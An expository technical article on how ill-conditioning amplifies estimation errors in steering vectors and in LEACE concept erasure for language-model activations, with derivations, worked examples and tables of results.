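# Ill-conditioning in representation editing and concept erasure

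## Background: editing activations and the condition number

Representation editing changes a trained neural network's behaviour by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, without changing its weights. Concept erasure is a form of representation editing that aims to remove information about a chosen attribute, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from the activations. Researchers fit these edits to a finite set of example texts, so every fitted quantity contains some error. Numerical analysts call a problem ill-conditioned when small errors of this sort become large errors in the answer. The textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms* quotes Alan Turing's 1948 remark that the term was sometimes used "merely as a term of abuse applicable to matrices or equations". Turing described an ill-conditioned set of equations as one in which small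 percentage errors in the coefficients may lead to large percentage errors in the solution.

### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector of numbers, usually thousands of them, and this vector is the activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, a layer does not replace the vector it receives but adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation at layer ℓ as the embedding of the input token plus the outputs of all the components up to that point:

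hₗ = h₀ + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + MLP output) of layer ℓ

Attention modules carry information between token positions, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks inside each layer) transform each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. Editing the stream amounts to adding another term to the sum, and every later layer receives that term in its input.

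The most popular edit, according to the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), is plain addition of a fixed vector, the steering vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave what has become a standard recipe for making one. They start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Each question yields two prompts that differ only in the answer letter at the end. They run both through the model, record the activation at the answer letter in one chosen layer, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences over all the questions. The result is v. While the model writes a reply, they replace the activation h at each position after the user's prompt by

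h + αv

where α is a multiplier that sets the strength, and its sign sets the direction.

Their example is sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user thinks. A user proposes eating only dessert. When the sycophancy vector is added at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B with a multiplier of 2, the model replies that this is a great idea. With a multiplier of −2, it declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar, calories and fat.

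The method is usually called difference of means, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The formula doesn't require pairs, and *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) states it for two separate sets of prompts, one with the behaviour to suppress and one with the behaviour to elicit. Pairing reduces noise because both averages cover the same questions, so whatever the questions contribute cancels. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair, and Panickssery and colleagues moved to hundreds, also to reduce noise. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Representation Engineering uses the first principal component of the difference vectors, the line along which they vary most, instead of their mean.

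### What concept erasure removes

Suppose an employer wants software that predicts people's professions from short biographies without using gender. A language model's activations for each biography contain information about both gender and profession. An eraser is a function that edits the activations to remove the information about gender while preserving as much other information as possible, including profession. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced least-squares concept erasure, uses this as one of its test cases.

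*LEACE* defines "drops out" in terms of linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant for each possible label. The activations linearly guard an attribute when no such classifier predicts it better than a constant guess that ignores the activation. The definition covers every convex loss function, including cross-entropy, so it does not depend on one way of scoring the guesses.

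Linear guarding holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, which is easy to check. One half of the proof shows that equal means are sufficient. A linear classifier's average score over a class is its score at the class mean, so if all the classes share one mean, they also share one average score. Since the loss is convex, replacing each score with that average cannot increase the expected loss. That replacement gives a constant guess, so no linear classifier beats the best constant.

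The same condition can be stated using covariance. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix Σ of the activations contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates, with the variances on its diagonal. For any direction u of length one, uᵀΣu is the variance of the activations along u. The cross-covariance matrix contains the covariance of each activation coordinate with each label. *LEACE* proves that the classes have equal means exactly when every entry of the cross-covariance matrix is zero.

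With two classes the cross-covariance reduces to a single vector, and it is a familiar one. Let a fraction p of the examples have the attribute, with mean activation μ₁, and let the others have mean μ₀. Then

cross-covariance = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

which is the difference of means again, up to a scale factor. Steering and linear erasure therefore begin from the same estimated direction when they use the same labelled data. A steering edit moves every activation by the same amount along it. An eraser moves each activation by a different amount, until the two class means coincide.

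The attribute can remain even when the class means are equal. For example, one class may be bunched around a point and the other spread in a ring around it. Both then have their mean at the centre, so no linear classifier separates them, but a circular boundary does.

More than one eraser can achieve linear guarding. A linear map P does so whenever it sends the cross-covariance to zero, which *LEACE* describes as a very weak condition. The map that sends every activation to zero satisfies it, but also destroys all other information. A less destructive candidate subtracts from each activation its component along μ₁ − μ₀, an operation the 2025 survey lists as vector rejection. *LEACE* selects the map that changes the activations least in mean square. Conditioning matters here because computing this map requires the covariance matrix and the inverse of its square root.

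### Gains and the condition number

A matrix A maps a vector v to another vector Av, usually of a different length. The ratio of the new length to the old is the gain of A in the direction of v. In the plane, the vectors of length one form a circle, and A maps that circle to an ellipse. The singular values of A are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. In higher dimensions, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, with one singular value per axis. The largest and smallest singular values are the largest and smallest gains A has in any direction. For a covariance matrix, the singular values are the variances along the principal axes of the data.

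The condition number κ of a matrix A is its largest gain divided by its smallest. Driscoll and Braun's textbook chapter *Conditioning of linear systems* defines it as ‖A‖ times ‖A⁻¹‖. The two definitions agree when lengths are Euclidean, because ‖A‖ is then the largest gain of A and ‖A⁻¹‖ is one over the smallest.

Their main result concerns the equation Ax = b, where A and b are known and x is wanted. Let b contain an error d, and let h be the error this causes in x, so that A(x + h) = b + d. Subtracting the exact equation leaves Ah = d, or h = A⁻¹d, and so ‖h‖ is at most ‖A⁻¹‖‖d‖. From b = Ax it also follows that ‖b‖ is at most ‖A‖‖x‖. Multiplying the two inequalities and dividing by ‖x‖‖b‖ gives

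‖h‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ · ‖d‖ / ‖b‖

The relative error in the solution is at most κ times the relative error in the data. A similar bound holds for small errors in A. The smallest possible κ is 1. As a rule of thumb, a κ of 10ᵗ means losing about t digits of accuracy. For a singular matrix, which maps some nonzero vector to zero, κ is infinite.

A simple example is A = diag(1, 0.001), which leaves the first coordinate alone and divides the second by 1,000. Its gains are 1 and 0.001, so κ = 1,000. If b = (1, 0), the solution is x = (1, 0). If the second entry of b is wrong by 0.001, solving the equation divides that error by 0.001, and x becomes (1, 1). A 0.1% error in b has become a 100% error in x, and this factor of 1,000 is the largest the bound allows.

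The same matrix can also be harmless. The table varies the true b and where the error falls, but keeps the size of the error at 0.1% of b.

| True b | Error in b | True x | Computed x | Relative error in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0.001) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 100% |
| (1, 0) | (0.001, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.001, 0) | 0.1% |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.001) | (0, 1000) | (0, 1001) | 0.1% |
| (0, 1) | (0.001, 0) | (0, 1000) | (0.001, 1000) | 0.0001% |

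The relative error grows by the full factor of κ only when the data lie along the direction of greatest gain and the error lies along the direction of least gain. A large condition number is therefore a reason to suspect damage, but it doesn't prove it. The condition number also depends on the choice of units. If we measure the second entry of b in thousandths, the matrix in this example becomes the identity, with κ = 1.

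Ill-conditioning is harder to spot when the weak direction does not line up with a coordinate. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) uses the matrix with 1 + ε on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. No entry is small, but the gains are 2 + ε and ε, so κ = 1 + 2/ε. This is a mild 9 when ε = 0.25, but 2,001 when ε = 0.001. When ε is small, a covariance matrix of this form describes two coordinates that nearly always move together. Their sum varies a lot and their difference very little, and inverting the matrix magnifies any error in the difference.

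Driscoll and Braun also run the experiment on a computer with Hilbert matrices, a notoriously ill-conditioned family whose entries are simple fractions. For a 6-by-6 example, κ is around 10⁸. They perturbed the matrix and the right-hand side by 10⁻¹⁰ each, and the solution moved by about 0.012%. For a 14-by-14 example they added no perturbation, but rounding at roughly the sixteenth digit gave the answer a relative error of 447%. A better algorithm would not have helped much, because conditioning is a property of the problem rather than the algorithm.

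When someone fits an edit, sampling error is usually much larger than rounding error. The mean of 1,000 independent examples typically misses the true mean by about 3% of the spread of the data. A κ that would remove only a few unimportant digits from an engineering calculation can amplify a 3% error enough to make the result useless, if the error falls in a weak direction.

Difference of means avoids matrix inversion, but subtraction can also be ill-conditioned. If two mean activations each have length 100 and differ by a vector of length 1, a 1% error in one of them is as long as the difference. Paired prompts reduce this problem because errors that both means share cancel in the subtraction.

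### Well-posed problems and inverse problems

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data (stability). A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed, whereas ill-conditioning is a matter of degree. If A is square and invertible, Ax = b is well-posed however large κ is, but when κ is large, a small relative change in b can cause a large relative change in x. If A is singular, the problem is ill-posed because Ax = b has no solution for some b and infinitely many for the rest.

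When a matrix is singular, the usual substitute for its inverse is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the directions with nonzero gain and sends the others to zero. The pseudoinverse always exists and is unique, but it can be unstable. For diag(1, δ), it is diag(1, 1/δ) when δ is nonzero and diag(1, 0) when δ is zero. The second entry therefore grows without limit as δ shrinks, then drops to zero when δ reaches zero. Near that point, a tiny error in estimating δ can determine whether the entry is huge or zero. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (Leonov and Lukyanenko, 2026) lists the pseudoinverse of a rank-deficient matrix among the ill-posed problems that occur even in finitely many dimensions.

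Under a theorem known as Bakushinsky's veto, a method cannot guarantee a stable solution to an ill-posed problem unless it explicitly uses the size of the errors in the data. The theorem is relevant to remedies such as ridge regularisation, which adds a multiple of the identity to a matrix before inverting it. No single multiple is right for all data, and noisier estimates generally need a larger one.

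An inverse problem is the task of finding a cause from its effect. In Leonov and Lukyanenko's notation, this means solving F(x) = y for the cause x, given the effect y and a known map F from causes to effects. In X-ray tomography, the standard example, the forward problem is to compute the shadows that a known body would cast, and the inverse problem is to work out the inside of the body from the measured shadows. Measurements contain noise, and the map from body to shadows usually has some very small gains, so plain inversion tends to magnify the noise.

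Choosing an edit is an inverse problem of this kind. It is easy to add a vector to the activations, run the remaining layers, and observe what changes. The designer instead starts with a desired change in behaviour and must find an edit that causes it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the aim of steering similarly, as a map that carries activations from one distribution to another while disturbing the activations behind unrelated reasoning as little as possible. All of Hadamard's conditions are in doubt here. There may be no edit of the permitted form that produces the desired change and nothing else. If the target is a single score and the activation has thousands of coordinates, many edits may reach it equally well, just as many linear maps satisfy the condition for linear guarding, so an extra requirement such as least change is needed to select one. The map F also varies with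 the text, since, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows. Stability depends on the gains of that later computation, which for small edits are the singular values of its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Where a gain is small, finding the edit requires dividing by it, which magnifies any error in the measured or desired effect by the reciprocal of the gain.

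## How an error in an edit grows into an error in behaviour

Fitting an edit can amplify errors in the estimated means and covariances, and the layers after the edit can further amplify the resulting error, which changes the model's output.

### From the data to the edit

Many edits are the solution δ of a linear system Aδ = b, where A and b both come from data. One example is the covariance-corrected mean difference, δ = A⁻¹b, where b is the difference between the two class means and A is the within-class covariance matrix of the activations. This is the direction used in linear discriminant analysis, which maximises the scatter between the classes relative to the scatter within them (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), it coincides with the plain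 difference of means when the classes have equal and spherical covariances, meaning the same variance in every direction. Otherwise, the inverse gives extra weight to directions in which the activations vary little.

Suppose the estimates are A + E and b + e, where E and e are errors. The fitted edit δ̂ then satisfies

(A + E)δ̂ = b + e

The true edit satisfies (A + E)δ = b + Eδ. Subtracting this leaves

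(A + E)(δ̂ − δ) = e − Eδ

so the error in the edit is (A + E)⁻¹(e − Eδ). The lecture notes *Error and Sensitivity Analysis for Systems of Linear Equations* prove that if ‖A⁻¹‖‖E‖ is below 1, then A + E is invertible and the norm of its inverse is at most ‖A⁻¹‖ / (1 − ‖A⁻¹‖‖E‖). It follows that

‖δ̂ − δ‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖(‖e‖ + ‖E‖‖δ‖) / (1 − ‖A⁻¹‖‖E‖)

Since ‖A⁻¹‖ is one over the smallest gain of A, the bound holds only while the error in the matrix is smaller than that gain. For a covariance matrix, the smallest gain is the lowest variance in any direction. An error of that size can make the estimated matrix singular, even if it is tiny compared with the total variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the estimated covariance can be nearly singular because there are many coordinates and few samples. Inverting it then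 greatly inflates coordinates that carry little information.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for a steering method that adds a ridge term to its matrix before solving. This bound also fails once the matrix error reaches the smallest eigenvalue, but the ridge term makes that eigenvalue larger.

Suppose the covariance is diag(1, 0.01), so that κ = 100, and the true mean difference is (1, 0). The corrected direction is then also (1, 0). If sampling error of 1% changes the estimated mean difference to (1, 0.01), the fit divides the second entry by 0.01, and the corrected direction becomes (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away from the true one.

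An error of this size is realistic. The second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, so with 200 independent examples in each class, the estimated difference between the class means is typically off by 0.1 × √(2/200) = 0.01. The typical error in the first coordinate is 0.1, which the example leaves out and the fit doesn't enlarge. After the fit, the typical errors are therefore 0.1 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. They differ by a factor of √κ = 10, not κ = 100, because the sampling error in a mean is smaller in directions of low variance.

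An error in the covariance has a similar effect. If the mean difference is exactly right but the estimated covariance has off-diagonal entries of 0.005 instead of the true value, 0, the fitted direction is about (1, −0.5). An error of this size is again typical for 400 examples.

### From the edit to the output

The layers after the edit compute a function of the activation. Entry (i, j) of its Jacobian J is the rate at which output i changes with activation coordinate j. A small edit δ changes the output by approximately Jδ. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses this approximation with the logits as the output. These are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The error in the edit, δ̂ − δ, likewise changes the output by approximately J(δ̂ − δ). The length of this change is at most the largest gain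 of J times the length of the error.

By the chain rule, J is the product of the layers' Jacobians. Each layer adds something to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity plus a matrix B, the Jacobian of what it adds. Wang and colleagues use this to bound how unequal the gains can become. If no B has a gain above ρ, where ρ < 1, each layer's gains lie between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and 20 layers, the gains from the edited layer to the last one lie between 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 and 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7. Mild distortion in each layer can therefore compound into a 55-fold difference between directions, though the difference may be smaller because one layer can shrink a direction that another has stretched.

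The Jacobian depends on the activation where it is computed, so the same error can matter in one prompt and hardly at all in another. An edit at one position can also affect tokens the model writes later. Shafran and Geva account for this by computing a Jacobian for each output position and adding up the effects.

### When the two amplifications compound

If E is small enough to ignore in the inverse, the two steps combine into

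unwanted change in output ≈ JA⁻¹(e − Eδ)

The worst-case amplification is the largest gain of the product JA⁻¹. It is at most ‖J‖ times ‖A⁻¹‖, but it can be much less. It reaches that limit only if J responds most strongly to the direction that A⁻¹ stretches most. So the amplifications compound when the network is sensitive to directions that the data determine poorly.

In the example, the fitted direction was (1, 1) and the correct one was (1, 0). Suppose the later layers have gains of 1 and 10 along the two coordinates. The output then changes by (1, 10), so the unwanted part is ten times the wanted part. With gains of 10 and 1, the change is (10, 1), so the unwanted part is a tenth of the wanted part. The table shows the unwanted output as a multiple of the wanted output for these and two other networks. It also shows the result of skipping the covariance correction and using the estimated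 mean difference (1, 0.01) as the edit.

| Gains of the later layers | Covariance-corrected edit (1, 1) | Plain difference of means (1, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 10 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.01 |
| (10, 1) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| (1, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, the network's gains equal the variances, so the two steps cancel exactly and the corrected edit still has the original 1% error.

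Computing a plain difference of means doesn't require inverting a matrix, so the fit is not ill-conditioned in this sense. Only the network's response can enlarge any error the subtraction leaves in b. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that plain difference-of-means vectors had 1–5% of their squared length along the directions to which behaviour is most sensitive. That small part caused a disproportionate share of the change in the output. For example, if the gain along those directions is ten times the gain elsewhere, a component with 2% of the squared length produces 67% of the squared change in output. But such a component may be part of the true mean difference rather than an error, in which case a larger sample won't remove it.

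The row of the table that best matches a real model depends on how the model's sensitivity to edits in each direction relates to the variance of its activations in that direction, and the evidence is mixed. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that random edits with the covariance of real activations changed the output of GPT-2 small more than random edits with no preferred direction. High-variance directions in that model therefore tend to be the more sensitive ones, which works against compounding. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) examined eighteen larger models and found that the direction that most directly raises the predicted token's score was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. Interventions on the low-variance remainder of the activation also disrupted the generated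 text, so compounding remains possible for at least some directions.

### Gain and condition number

The condition number κ is the ratio of a map's largest gain to its smallest, so a large κ does not mean that the map enlarges edits. A map with gains of 1 and 0.0000001 has a κ of ten million but never lengthens an edit. If all the gains are 1,000, κ is 1 and every edit becomes a thousand times longer. Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant scales all its gains equally, so κ does not change.

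When someone applies an edit, the largest gain of J limits the size of the output error. κ matters when someone starts from a desired output and solves for the edit. Suppose the gains are again 1 and 0.0000001 and the desired output is (1, 0), but a measurement error of one millionth turns it into (1, 0.000001). Solving for the edit gives (1, 10), which is mostly error. If one tests this edit on the same prompt, the output looks right because the map shrinks the error back to one millionth. On another prompt the Jacobian is different, and if the second gain is 0.1 while the first is still 1, the unwanted output is as large as the wanted one.

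The largest gain limits the absolute size of the error, but a designer also wants to know how it compares with the intended effect. *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) gives a formula for the relative sensitivity of any smooth function f at a point x:

‖x‖‖J(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

For a linear map applied to an edit, this equals the largest gain divided by the gain in the direction of the edit. In the running example, it is 10 for the network with gains (1, 10) and 1 for the network with gains (10, 1). It equals κ only if the intended edit lies along the direction of least gain. When κ is in the millions, an edit in that direction would have almost no effect on behaviour, so nobody would choose it.

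Azizi and colleagues report condition numbers of 50 or more, in every setting they tested, for a matrix that measures how strongly behaviour responds to changes in the steering vector. These numbers show how unequal the sensitivities are across directions. They are not factors by which the error in a difference-of-means vector grows, because computing that vector doesn't involve inverting the matrix.

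### Failures that are not ill-conditioning

Ill-conditioning makes errors larger, so it can do no harm when there are no errors. If an edit's failure would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind and exact computation, something other than ill-conditioning is at least partly responsible.

An oversized step would remain. As long as the output changes by Jδ, a larger multiplier increases the wanted and unwanted effects in the same proportion, and the ratios in the table stay the same. If side effects grow faster than the intended effect as the multiplier rises, the linear approximation has failed. Wang and colleagues work out a step length that is guaranteed to be safe for a related approximation. They estimate how far an edit moves the next-token distribution by a quadratic term, which for a step of length r is at least ½mr², where m is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix they invert.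 The terms they neglect are at most Cr³ for some constant C. The neglected terms therefore stay below a fraction t of the quadratic one as long as

r ≤ tm / (2C)

The guarantee is very conservative. In synthetic models small enough to solve exactly, Wang and colleagues took steps whose median length was 82 to 1,183 times this limit, and the steps still pointed in almost exactly the best direction. Ill-conditioning can also make a step too long, because the amplified error adds to the edit's length. In the running example, it makes the edit 41% longer.

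Curvature means that the Jacobian changes from one activation to another. Without curvature, no step would be too long, but shortening the step does not fix every problem that curvature causes. Shafran and Geva found that a direction can promote its concept in one context and suppress it in another. When this happens, a fixed vector will fail on some prompts, however precisely it is estimated. Curvature can also make a local measurement miss an effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early-layer activations by increasing angles and measured the response near the end of the network. The response stayed low over a range of small angles, which researchers call an activation plateau, and then rose. A Jacobian computed on the plateau predicts a weak response at every distance and misses the rise.

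A badly defined concept comes from faulty examples. If most of the texts that show a behaviour are also about one topic, their mean activation reflects both the behaviour and the topic. Collecting more texts of the same kind only makes the estimate of this mixture more accurate. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed their training data towards one topic. An uncorrected mean-based vector then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, where 1 would mean the two were parallel.

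Two concepts may also share a direction inside the model. Let u and w be vectors of length one along which the model represents two concepts, and let c be their cosine. Adding u to an activation raises the reading along w by c, even if the estimate of u is perfect. The shortest edit that raises the reading along u by 1 and leaves the reading along w alone is

(u − cw) / (1 − c²)

and its length is 1/√(1 − c²). This is 1.25 when c = 0.6 and about 7.1 when c = 0.99. When c = 1 no such edit exists. The overlap itself is not ill-conditioning, but separating two concepts that nearly coincide is an ill-conditioned problem, and a designer who tries it will magnify any error in u or w.

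## Fitting an eraser when the covariance is nearly singular

LEACE requires the edited activations to have exactly zero cross-covariance with the labels. Many linear maps satisfy this condition, and LEACE uses the inverse of the covariance matrix only to choose among them. A nearly singular covariance can therefore make the choice of map unstable while the condition still holds. A small sample, however, can break the condition even when the covariance is perfectly conditioned.

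### The steps of LEACE

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, μ their mean, and C their cross-covariance with the labels, with one column per class. The entry of C for coordinate i and class j is

P(class j) × (mean of xᵢ in class j − overall mean of xᵢ)

so C is zero exactly when all the classes have the same mean. Equal means are enough for linear guarding, by the averaging argument in the background section. *LEACE* also proves the converse. Suppose no linear classifier beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy loss. The best constant guess predicts each class with its overall frequency. If no small weight vector for class j can improve on that guess, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to that vector must be zero. The derivative equals

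P(class j) × (overall mean − mean of class j)

so each class mean equals the overall mean. A linear map P changes the cross-covariance from C to PC, and it therefore achieves linear guarding exactly when PC = 0.

LEACE applies the map of this kind that changes the activations least in mean square:

1. Centre the activation by subtracting μ.
2. Whiten it by multiplying by W = Σ^(−1/2).
3. Project it orthogonally onto the subspace that the columns of WC span. Call this projection Π.
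4. Unwhiten the result by multiplying by W⁻¹, and subtract it from the original activation.

As a formula,

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − μ)

If Σ is singular, pseudoinverses take the place of the inverses.

Whitening comes from the requirement to change the activations as little as possible. Any centred activation can be written as Σ^(1/2)y, where y has identity covariance. The mean squared change is then the sum of the squared entries of PΣ^(1/2) − Σ^(1/2), and PC = 0 means PΣ^(1/2) maps the columns of WC to zero. The closest matrix to Σ^(1/2) with that property is Σ^(1/2)(I − Π), so P = Σ^(1/2)(I − Π)Σ^(−1/2).

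With two classes, let d = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the class means. The formula becomes

r(x) = x − d · dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The eraser moves every activation along d. It decides how far by reading the activation along Σ⁻¹d, which is parallel to the covariance-corrected mean difference of linear discriminant analysis. For example, let Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and d = (1, 0.1). If an activation differs from the mean by (a, b), the eraser subtracts

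(0.5a + 5b) × (1, 0.1)

The low-variance coordinate b has ten times the weight of a.

Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL) avoids whitening by projecting out the columns of C, and it also achieves linear guarding. *LEACE* compares SAL with its own method by erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, and LEACE did less damage in the other six models too. Whitening is therefore worth using when the covariance estimate is good. These erasers were fitted on about 4.2 million tokens, far more than most concept datasets contain.

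### Where the instability enters

Whitening divides each principal direction of the data by its standard deviation, so it multiplies a direction with variance 0.0001 by 100. Miao, Qu and Zhang (2026), in *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis*, bound the resulting error. Suppose the true and estimated covariances differ by E, and every eigenvalue of both is at least m. Then the whitening matrices differ by at most

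‖Ŵ − W‖ ≤ ‖E‖ / (2m^1.5)

For a single variance s, the bound follows from the derivative of s^(−1/2), which is −1/(2s^1.5). For matrices, Miao and colleagues write the inverse square root as

Σ^(−1/2) = (1/π) ∫₀^∞ t^(−1/2) (Σ + tI)⁻¹ dt

At each t, the inverses for the true and estimated matrices differ by at most ‖E‖/(m + t)², and integrating over t gives the bound. Their paper is about spatial statistics, but the proof holds for any positive definite matrices.

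With m = 0.01 and ‖E‖ = 0.001, the whitening matrix can be off by 0.5, which is 5% of its largest possible gain of 10. With m = 0.001 and the same E, it can be off by 15.8, which is 50% of its largest possible gain of 31.6.

LEACE projects onto the columns of WC, so errors in C matter as well. Miao and colleagues bound the error in an association matrix that has been whitened on both sides. LEACE doesn't whiten the labels, which removes one of their three terms and leaves

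‖ŴĈ − WC‖ ≤ ‖Ĉ − C‖/√m + ‖C‖‖E‖/(2m^1.5)

If two equally common classes have means a distance of 1 apart, and the label is recorded as a single 0 or 1, then ‖C‖ = 0.25. With m = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in C and an error of 0.001 in Σ, the bound is 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225. The length of WC is at most the standard deviation of the label, which is 0.5 here. So in the worst case, a 4% error in C and an error in Σ one-tenth the size of the smallest variance together produce an error almost half as large as the strongest possible signal.

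Sampling error usually does less harm than the bound allows. The bound covers the case where all of E falls on the direction of least variance. In any direction fixed in advance, though, the variance estimated from n normally distributed examples is typically off by a fraction √(2/n) of the true variance, whether that variance is large or small. With 1,000 examples, the error is about 4.5%.

This reassurance fails when the number of coordinates is comparable to the number of examples, because the lowest estimated variances are then far too small. For example, if 1,024 uncorrelated coordinates have equal variance, the true κ is 1, but a covariance estimated from 2,048 examples has a κ of about 34, by the Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory. With 1,024 examples or fewer, the estimate is singular.

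Whitening errors change the eraser, but they do not stop it from erasing the estimated concept direction. In the two-class formula, the fraction equals 1 when x − μ = d, and this remains true if any other positive definite matrix replaces Σ⁻¹. In the earlier example, suppose the estimated variance of the second coordinate is 0.005 instead of 0.01. The eraser now subtracts

(0.33a + 6.67b) × (1, 0.1)

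The eraser still sends d, the difference between the class means, to zero, but it disturbs the rest of the activation differently. An error in d does break guarding, because an eraser that uses an estimate d̂ removes d̂ exactly and leaves part of the true d.

### How close to singular are language-model activations?

Published condition numbers for activations are scarce, and they depend heavily on how the researchers estimated the covariance. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates each layer's covariance in a language model from 600 activations and adds 0.001 to every eigenvalue. The resulting condition number κ is below 4×10⁵ at every layer. But 600 activations span at most 599 dimensions after centring, and the residual stream usually has thousands. The raw estimate is then singular, and its smallest eigenvalue after regularisation is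 just the added 0.001. The bound on κ therefore implies that the largest eigenvalue is below about 400, but it doesn't limit how small the true variances are. Adding 0.0001 instead would have made κ about ten times larger.

At some points in a network, the true covariance is exactly singular. Many transformers normalise the residual stream before each attention module or MLP, often with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates, rescales the result to a fixed length, and multiplies coordinate i by a learned factor γᵢ. The coordinates sum to zero before that last multiplication, so a weighted sum of the outputs with weights 1/γᵢ is the same for every input. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, prove that the outputs therefore have zero variance along the vector of 1/γᵢ. In nine LayerNorm models with random weights, the direction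 of least measured variance matched this prediction to four decimal places. Five models with RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction, had no such direction. Training produced further directions with almost no variance.

The part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE* applied its erasers immediately after normalisation, and its Pythia models use LayerNorm. The pseudoinverse correctly ignores a direction with exactly zero variance, which carries no information because every activation has the same value there. On a computer, though, rounding usually turns the zero into a tiny number, so the program needs a cutoff below which it treats a variance as zero.

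The cutoff can also discard a real signal. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 10⁻⁶ and the means of two equally common classes differ by 0.001 along it. A linear classifier can rescale the coordinate and, if the classes are normally distributed, predict the class correctly about 72% of the time. If the cutoff is above 10⁻⁶, the eraser leaves this coordinate untouched and linear guarding fails. Raising small eigenvalues to a minimum value avoids this leak because the matrix stays positive definite.

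The residual stream before normalisation has no guaranteed zero direction. Shirodkar and Narayanan found that in 13 of 14 trained transformers, its smallest singular value never fell below its value at the input. The exception, Gemma 4 31B, had a near-zero direction. At the top of the spectrum, a few coordinates and tokens produce very large values. According to *ICA Lens* (2026), an algorithm that starts by whitening raw activations often converged slowly or unstably, and first dividing each activation by its length usually helped.

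Weak directions matter more if concepts lie in them. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for each token. In 13 of 17 models, the vectors aligned more with the low-variance directions of that matrix's covariance than random vectors did. The finding is only suggestive because LEACE inverts a different covariance. In weight editing, a related field, *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its running covariance is worst conditioned early in a long series of edits. It suggests that whitening may over-amplify weak directions at that stage, which could explain some weak early results.

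### What a small sample leaves behind

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a concept survives erasure on real features. The concept was whether a hand is touching an object, and the features were 1,024-dimensional and came from V-JEPA2, a frozen video model. Of the two datasets, 100DOH consists of labelled images, and TouchMoment pairs the start of a touch with the same video half a second earlier. The feature covariance had a κ of 9.1×10⁴ on 100DOH and 3.1×10⁵ on TouchMoment.

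They split the training data into three parts that shared no source videos. They fitted LEACE on the first part, trained a new classifier (the attacker) on the edited features of the second, and tested it on the third. Their version of LEACE used shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a multiple of the identity. They scored the attacker by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

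The split matters because an eraser makes the class means of its own training sample exactly equal. An attacker trained on the same examples therefore learns nothing and scores exactly 0.500 on test data, which makes the erasure look perfect.

As a control, Jin and colleagues generated 1,024 independent normal features with equal variance and defined the concept as the sign of the first one. The covariance is the identity, so κ = 1. They erased the concept by projecting out the estimated difference of means, which involves no whitening.

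| Examples used to fit the eraser | Synthetic features (κ = 1) | 100DOH (κ = 9.1×10⁴) | TouchMoment (κ = 3.1×10⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 | 0.876 | 0.927 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 0.683 | – | – |
| 4,000 | 0.622 | – | 0.626 |
| 6,000 | – | 0.647 | – |
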